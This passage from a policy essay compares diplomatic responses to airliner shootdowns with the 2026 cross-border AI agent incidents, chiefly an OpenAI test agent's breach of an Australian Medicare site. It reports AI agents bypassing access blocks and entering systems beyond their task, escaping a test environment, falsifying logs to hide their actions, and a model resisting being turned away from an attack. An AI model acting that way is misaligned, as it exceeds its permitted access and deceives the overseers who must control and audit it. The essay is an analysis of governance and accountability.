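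A credible penalty would have the best chance of changing these earlier decisions, but it would have to outweigh strong military reasons to take the risk. A week after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission* reported that Admiral Crowe called the Gulf mission "an accident waiting to happen". He still supported keeping an Aegis cruiser there because of Iran's anti-ship missiles.

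Officers are also punished for failing to defend against a real attack, as the captain of the Stark was. A foreign government's response will persuade crews to hold their fire only if it outweighs those punishments, which come sooner and from the officers' own superiors.

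## How have governments reacted to the first AI accidents that crossed borders?

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes without its developer or any government intending it. In the cross-border cases of 2026, AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, entered computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. None of the AI accidents known to have crossed a border has killed anyone, so the reactions to them are weak evidence of how governments would respond to hundreds of deaths. They do show whom an injured government blames when the system at fault belongs to a foreign company.

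In the best-documented case, an agent run by the American company OpenAI got into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. A researcher quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* thought this might be the first time an agent had hacked into a government by its own choice.

### Fourteen weeks from the breach to the announcement

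OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by having it research public spending on medicine. The Medicare site blocked the model's access to some of the data, but the model got in anyway, read non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

Many of the dates below come from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline.

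| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site (still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past tests |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
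| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the site has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government announces its plans for new AI laws |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. Nobody raised it when Altman met Marles, according to Guardian Australia, as relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. The company then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and called the breach a security vulnerability.

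The Australian government was slow too. The email's contents took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and the public heard five days after that. The government was responsible for about a third of the 43 days between OpenAI's internal record and the announcement.

### Whom did Australia hold to account?

Albanese called OpenAI's Altman to express Australia's "extreme concern" and told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He was in New York for the UN General Assembly at the time and could easily have publicly criticized the United States as well, but his reported complaints were all about OpenAI.

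The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a forensic investigation. It said its inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

At the same time, ministers played down the damage. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the documents released in November show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. After the shootdowns, the government that got its first account wrong was usually the responsible one, but here it was the injured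 one, probably because ministers were trying to calm people before they had all the facts.

OpenAI apologised publicly in late September and announced its own Australian taskforce. Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began by apologising again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon said the company had learned that it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. OpenAI was also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

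Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. His staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical people, he said in testimony reported in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains why Altman didn't warn Marles when they met, when it would have been easy to do so. OpenAI had since improved, and in the week before the hearing it told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

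Nobody in the Australian government seems to have suggested that OpenAI, let alone the US government, meant to break in. This helps explain why the dispute stayed between a government and a company. No American official took part in the test, though a developer's home state may still have legal duties. Australia also relies on the United States for its defence and would have had little to gain from widening the dispute.

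If relations between Australia and the United States do worsen, the cause may be Australia's new rules rather than the breach. Dar (2026), in *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*, noted that policy experts interviewed by Reuters thought tougher AI laws could further strain relations, which Australia's social media ban for teenagers had already tested. After a shootdown, the injured state's complaints cause the friction, but here the complaints might come from the responsible company's home state.

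### New rules for everyone, and no penalty for OpenAI

On 10 November Albanese released 18 recommendations from a review by government agencies and accepted all of them. He kept the review itself secret, and suggested that national security was the reason. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the plans include:

- a regulator that can fine or otherwise penalise AI companies if they break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report incidents quickly;
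- safety assessments of AI models by the government's AI Safety Institute;
- a possible crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", a comparison with a gun that goes off by accident. Under a law based on this principle, a company could not escape blame just by showing that it had not intended the harm, but it could still argue that its precautions were reasonable. Whether precautions were reasonable is close to the question lawyers ask about an honest misidentification.

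The plans are less definite than the announcement made them sound. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting of incidents, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the text, which recommends only that the government "consider" it. The government intends to put the safety rules to parliament in 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Ministers have not said how soon a company would have to report an incident. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report, so this part of the plan should be easy to pass.

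OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This reason is odd because the victim was the government, which could presumably have reported one. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. Albanese avoided answering when a reporter asked whether this was why OpenAI had escaped charges.

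### The same four tests

The Australian case has so far produced none of the four outcomes, judged by the same tests as the shootdowns but with the company in place of the responsible state.

There has been condemnation but no punishment. The planned penalties would apply to future incidents at any company. There is no sign that Australia restricted OpenAI's business. In October the company was still involved in building a large data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP report in The Standard.

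That investment is one possible reason for the mild treatment. Australia wants to attract data centres, and Marles argued that the country had to engage with the leading AI companies to influence them. But Australia had already refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when they train their models. The small amount of damage and the quick apologies explain the mild treatment at least as well, and one case isn't enough to tell the explanations apart.

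There is also no sign that Australia asked for compensation. It could have claimed the cost of the investigation and repairs, as Canada billed the Soviet Union for the search after Cosmos 954. But the costs were probably small, and a bill might have started an argument about how the government had left an old website open to attack. The government services minister, Katy Gallagher, had already asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site.

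OpenAI reported the breach rather than denying it, and Kwon agreed that it might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That admission matters because the test for denial only works when the injured state knows something has happened. When an airliner disappears, the passengers' families and the airline want to know why, and the responsible government has to say something. But if an AI company discovers a breach from its own records and stays silent, no outsider will ask about it. For incidents like this, the time between discovery and notice is a better measure of candour than the first public statement.

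Much of Australia's anger was about the 29-day delay, just as much of Kirkpatrick's and Aliyev's had been about cover-ups. OpenAI behaved much better than the Soviet Union, since it volunteered the information and did not hide the evidence, but it got less credit for this because of the delay.

There was no escalation either, but nobody would expect a country to threaten an ally with force over a statistics website. The lack of escalation is therefore almost no evidence of how governments would react to more serious accidents.

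### Why the other intrusions drew less foreign reaction

OpenAI discovered the Australian breach because of a later one. In July 2026, its agents left a closed test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose website AI developers use to share code. OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which agents did things nobody had intended.

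Hugging Face suffered a more serious intrusion than Services Australia. But the developer and the victim were both American companies, so no foreign government had the same grounds for complaint as Australia. Two targets that OpenAI's agents failed to get into in May, a digital library at the University of New Mexico and the public data site Data USA, were also American.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, and Google's Gemini, a product already in public use, also got into several systems. AFP's report does not name the victims in either case. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. A government can react only if it knows its country was affected. Unless a company names the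 victims or informs their governments, outsiders can't tell whether an intrusion crossed a border.

The main American regulatory action reported that autumn was an investigation of the whole AI industry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. The Hugging Face breach probably did not cause it, because Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. An American investigation of American companies also does not show how the US government would respond if a foreign system broke into an American agency.

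Australia's case stands out because the victim was a government and the prime minister chose to announce the breach himself. The breach also involved Medicare, which Australians trust and value. Many Australians were already uneasy about AI. In a survey that August, before respondents had heard of the breach, 44% called AI a risk and only 17% an opportunity.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

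On 25 September, the day after Albanese's announcement, the United States said it had agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement followed a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The two governments planned to talk again by November.

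None of the intrusions described here is known to have involved China. If none did, the two governments agreed on the channel before they had an accident to dispute. By contrast, the link between air traffic controllers around the North Pacific came two years after KAL 007.

The channel could be useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, or a Chinese one into an American agency. Australia readily believed that OpenAI had made a mistake, but China did not believe the United States when it said it had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and China would have similar reasons to suspect that an AI intrusion was deliberate. By sending an early message, the government on the other side would at least show that it was not hiding the intrusion.

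Governments can tell each other only what they know, so a channel between them would not have helped Australia in the 83 days before OpenAI's email unless the company had told American officials first. A state that had attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim that the attack was an accident. A claim of accident would be more convincing if it came with the agent's records, which show what the developer asked the agent to do and what it did. Those records may also reveal how an unreleased model works, so a company would be reluctant to let its government hand them to a rival.

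## How far does the record of shootdowns apply to AI accidents?

Shootdowns and AI accidents both harm foreigners whom no government meant to harm. They also differ in ways that would change how governments respond, though not all in the same direction.

| Feature | Shootdown | AI accident | Likely effect on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Usually a state's armed forces | Usually a private company's system | Less risk of force, more lawsuits and regulation |
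| Who holds the evidence | Many people: wreckage, radar, photographs, witnesses | Mostly the developer, in its logs | Later discovery and more suspicion |
| How long the harm lasts | Minutes | Possibly days or weeks | Urgent demands to stop the system |
| How many could die | Roughly the number aboard | From nobody to far more than an airliner holds | Hard to predict for a very large toll |
| Whether it can happen again the next day | Only if another crew makes a similar mistake | Yes, because other copies have the same fault | Bans first, money later |

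### A company in place of a missile crew

Australia could blame OpenAI for the Medicare breach without accusing the United States of anything. An injured state has that option whenever a company's system causes the harm. This makes escalation less likely, because no foreign government has to defend the actions of its military.

A company is also easier to sue than a state. States can usually claim immunity in foreign courts, and families who win may still collect nothing, as relatives of flight 752's victims found in Ontario. An AI company has offices, customers and bank accounts in places where a court can enforce a judgment.

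The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) pointed to the American hacking law, which covers anyone who intentionally enters a protected computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. A plaintiff could argue that it is reckless to have a powerful model exploit software flaws with its safeguards off and some internet access. The company would probably reply that it never intended the break-in. No court has decided how this law applies to the most advanced models. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), a company in California cannot escape liability by blaming the AI itself, but it can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame.

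Compensation is therefore more likely than after a shootdown, if the company can afford it. But the company's home state also has an excuse to stay out of the dispute.

### When a state answers for a company

A company's conduct counts as its state's own act if the company works under the state's instructions or control, as an armed group's does. The International Law Commission's articles add two other situations:

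- The company exercises governmental powers that the law has given it, such as running a prison.
- The state adopts the conduct as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the militants who had seized the American embassy in Tehran.

A state does not become responsible for a company's actions just by licensing the company or buying its products. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, states that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. That is right for a company's own tests, but too broad for agents that an army or intelligence agency runs. Some cases will fall between the two. Another article in Just Security describes an American programme under which private companies would carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. If an agent on such a mission disabled a hospital, the injured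 state would have a much stronger argument that the United States was responsible than if the accident had happened in a company's own test.

If the conduct cannot be attributed to the home state, the injured state can still argue that the home state broke its own duty of due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent harm from its territory. The duty comes largely from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 without establishing who had laid the mines. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, applies the court's rule to AI. Under that rule, a state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate other states' rights.

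The Trail Smelter case is closer to an AI accident because a private company caused the harm. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000 for the early damage, and an arbitral tribunal awarded another $78,000. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also limited how the smelter could operate. But Canada had agreed beforehand to arbitrate and to pay for proven damage, which no state has done for AI.

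To win a due-diligence case over an AI accident, the injured state would have to show that the home state knew or should have known of the danger and had reasonable means to reduce it. The Partnership on AI's staff call the due-diligence duty arguable. They also note that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and an AI agent's behaviour may be unpredictable.

For the United States, at least, that defence is getting weaker. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that on 16 October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaches its limits without anyone telling it to. A government that has defined a danger in writing can't easily claim that it never foresaw it. Washington can also stop a model abruptly. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an export-control directive that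 barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models and in effect disabled them for every customer, though the directive was not a response to an accident.

A state that took reasonable care may owe nothing, however many people died. The International Law Commission began work on such harm in 1978, according to a United Nations note, and finished a set of principles on sharing the loss in 2006. The principles recommend prompt compensation without proof of fault, but they are not binding. They also cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, so they might not apply to a software failure. There is no treaty for AI equivalent to the Space Liability Convention.

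### Evidence on the developer's servers

It may be harder to identify who is responsible for an AI accident than for a shootdown. Anyone nearby with a camera could record the smoke trail of the missile that hit MH17, but the traces an AI intrusion leaves on the victim's computers may not show whose system it was. For example, the research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June 2026, but it could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

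Investigators could normally settle the question from the developer's logs, but even these may be unreliable. Agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Shootdown investigations don't have this problem with wreckage, which can't alter itself.

The Corfu Channel ruling would help an injured state that could not get the logs. The court accepted that a victim often can't obtain direct proof from territory that another state controls, so it allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But it also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, partly to secure evidence. A government that broke into a developer's servers to copy its logs would face a similar objection.

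### Harm that continues, and may return

A shootdown is over before any diplomat hears of it, but an AI accident may still be under way. The AI intrusions that companies and testers had disclosed by early August 2026 took at least several days to detect, and sometimes weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Stopping the system may also be hard. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic had found it very difficult to turn its model Mythos 5 away from an attack during a test, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

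An injured state's first demand would therefore be to stop the system. If the home state is in breach at all, the injured state would have more lawful leverage than after a shootdown, because it may use countermeasures to end an ongoing breach.

The Chernobyl disaster may be a better guide to AI accidents than any shootdown. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. While the danger lasted, other governments wanted information more than money. Within five months governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, but no foreign state is known to have obtained compensation from the Soviet Union.

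The same fault can also cause harm again the next day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault appears in one task out of a million and that a company's agents carry out five million tasks a day. The chance of at least one repeat within a day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 99.3%.

An apology and a promise to be careful would be worth little against those odds. The injured state would want the company to withdraw the model or prove that the model had been fixed. The Hugging Face breach led US politicians to propose an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require companies to have a single point from which they could shut down their AI (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, 2026).

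The possible death toll is the hardest difference to assess. None of the accidents compared here killed more than 298 people. The record may suggest how governments would react to 300 deaths from an AI accident, but predicting their reaction to 30,000 would be mostly guesswork.

### Accidents with military AI

The shootdown record applies best to accidents with AI weapons, because armed forces would again be doing the firing. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that such weapons would make it harder to tell a mistake from a decision. If an autonomous ship fires on a foreign patrol, the other side may not know whether the ship's commanders intended it. People can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but a machine follows its programming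 even when that no longer makes sense, and nobody can call it back if its communications fail.

They suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their warships. It would regulate how autonomous ships and aircraft behave, and other states could observe that behaviour without seeing the software. It might also include a hotline and advance notice of deployments in disputed areas.

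Two of their other ideas apply directly to the shootdowns. States could keep autonomous weapons out of some areas, such as those near airline routes, and could program the weapons never to fire first. That rule might be easier to impose on an uncrewed ship than on a human crew, because no one on board would die if the ship were hit first.

Horowitz and Scharre offered these as ideas for discussion and acknowledged their limits. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. Countries also break rules that put them at a disadvantage, as they did with the rules on submarine warfare in the First World War.

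Progress since then has been slow. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant in a later workshop thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. Horowitz (2026) argued for an agreement again in *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, and suggested building on existing American and Chinese talks about incidents at sea. But the United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

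Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Human control would help with some errors, but the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from Aegis. AI may also leave people too little time to think. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warned that even AI outside the nuclear forces could shorten the time to detect threats and coordinate a response in a crisis.

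Legal scholars have looked more closely at decisions made before anyone fires. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state may be responsible for failing to ensure, when it develops or buys a system, that the system complies with international law. The European Court of Human Rights criticised Russia on similar grounds over the MH17 launcher. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) goes further and argues that courts should look at causation and foreseeability, because intent may be impossible to establish when an AI system acted. This would be a smaller change than it seems, since most rules of state responsibility do not require intent.

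### Would threats of sabotage prevent accidents?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring dangerous AI projects before they cause harm. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps through covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and the paper argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

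They are mainly concerned with dominance, not accidents. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states might also sabotage a project because they fear a rival is building a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

The shootdown record gives the proposal some support. Threats are most likely to work on decisions that officials have time to consider. Whether to build a dangerous system is such a decision, and sabotage would harm the developer far more than paying victims' families would.

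The record also suggests several ways in which the threat could go wrong:

- The saboteur has to identify the right target from outside. American planners had good satellites and plenty of time in 1999, and still bombed the Chinese embassy. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also run services that hospitals depend on.
- Accidents would look like sabotage. Soviet officers who were tracking an American spy plane gave KAL 007 the same track number. A government that expects sabotage would be just as quick to misread a stray AI agent in one of its laboratories.
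- Developers would have a reason to hide accidents, since reporting one might persuade a rival that the project was dangerous enough to attack.

Supporters of the proposal also cannot assume from the lack of military retaliation after shootdowns that sabotage would go unanswered. The government responsible for a shootdown could at least call it a mistake, whereas sabotage is deliberate. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is a closer precedent. Iraq did not strike back at once, but it moved its nuclear weapons work into secret facilities. If AI developers did the same, other countries would find out even less about accidents.

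### A hypothetical: 300 deaths in foreign hospitals

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the new channel between Washington and Beijing to cover incidents such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, according to VOA. Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing gets into software used by hospitals in another country. The agent disables the hospitals' records, laboratories and some equipment for four days, and 300 people die. The two countries are on reasonable terms but are not allies.

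The number of deaths would be in dispute. An airline's passenger list identifies who died in a shootdown, but many hospital patients are already dangerously ill and might have died without the outage. If 2,000 people would normally have died in those hospitals over the period and 2,300 did, the outage killed about 300 of them. Without other evidence, the chance that it killed any particular patient who died is 300 ÷ 2,300, or 13%. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so most families could not win on the statistics alone. A government could claim for all 300 deaths more easily than the families could sue one by one.

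With a quick admission, events might go like this:

| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | The company finds the cause, stops the agent and tells both governments | Conjecture: most companies took longer in 2026 |
| Day 5 | The home state's leader expresses regret | Precedent: the Stark and the Chinese embassy, though those states had fired themselves |
| Week 2 | The injured state blocks the company's products until it sees proof of a fix | Conjecture |
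| Month 3 | The company offers the families money without admitting liability | Precedent for states; conjecture for an AI company |
| Year 1 | The injured state plans stricter rules for all AI companies | Precedent: Australia |
| Year 2 | The parties settle and no court rules on fault | Precedent: the Stark and Siberia Airlines 1812 |

Compensation for 300 deaths would come to about $75 million at the average rate for Iran Air 655, or about $222 million at the rate Iraq paid for the sailors on the Stark. A leading AI company could probably afford either sum, so paying would be a smaller obstacle than agreeing on who had died because of the outage.

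With a denial, the same accident could turn out very differently:

| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–4 | The injured state suspects an attack by a hostile government | Precedent: Zelensky's early blame of Russia over Przewodów |
| Day 4 | The company finds the cause in its logs and says nothing | Partial precedent: OpenAI waited at least 29 days, but then reported the breach itself |
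| Month 3 | Investigators trace the intrusion to the company, which denies it, and the home state backs the company | Precedent for denial by states; conjecture that a state would lie for a company |
| Month 4 | The injured state bans the company and restricts other business with the home state | Precedent: the sanctions on Aeroflot after KAL 007 |
| Year 1 | An employee leaks the logs | Conjecture |
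| Year 2 onwards | The injured state brings a due-diligence claim, and the home state contests the court's jurisdiction | Precedent: Corfu Channel for the claim; Iran Air 655 and flight 752 for the objections |
| Year 5 | The families have received little or nothing | Precedent: KAL 007; but a company is easier to sue than the Soviet Union was |

The greatest danger comes in the first four days, before anyone has denied anything. Patients are dying, the systems are still down, and the victims' government may think it is under attack. The new incident channel is partly meant for this situation. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the proposal included telling the other side when an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack.

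A warning helps only if the other side believes it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche called the channel a step in the right direction but said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The governments would also need to agree beforehand on what to report. On 19 November Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed what minimal safeguards would mean, according to iDNES.cz's *Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*.

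If the injured state were much stronger than the home state and hostile to it, the rest of both timelines would be conjecture too, because none of the eleven accidents fits that description.

### The case against the comparison

A critic could say that shootdowns are the wrong precedent for AI accidents. In almost every case, soldiers fired a weapon built to destroy aircraft, and governments then protected their soldiers and their military secrets. An AI accident would look more like an industrial disaster. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. India pursued the company, not the United States, and nobody considered using force. On this view, anyone who wants to know what follows an AI accident should study companies and courts rather than shootdowns.

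Bhopal is probably a better guide than the shootdowns to who would be sued after an AI accident, but its aftermath was much like that of several shootdowns. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker. It settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, more than four years after the leak, and the United States later refused to extradite the company's former chairman. After the shootdown of Iran Air 655, the cause was also disputed, and payment was also delayed and came without a ruling on fault. These outcomes seem to depend less on whether a weapon was involved than on the risks of admitting fault and the difficulty of forcing a foreigner to pay.

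The critic has a better argument about fear. After a shootdown, the injured state did not expect the same crew to destroy another airliner soon afterwards. A government that had just lost 300 hospital patients to an AI system might believe that the system could do it again, or do something worse, and that its makers could not control it. Its response would then depend less on how much it blamed anyone than on whether it thought it could prevent the next accident. Even Przewodów, where a wider war was possible, is a weak guide to this kind of fear, because everyone involved understood how an air-defence missile could go astray.
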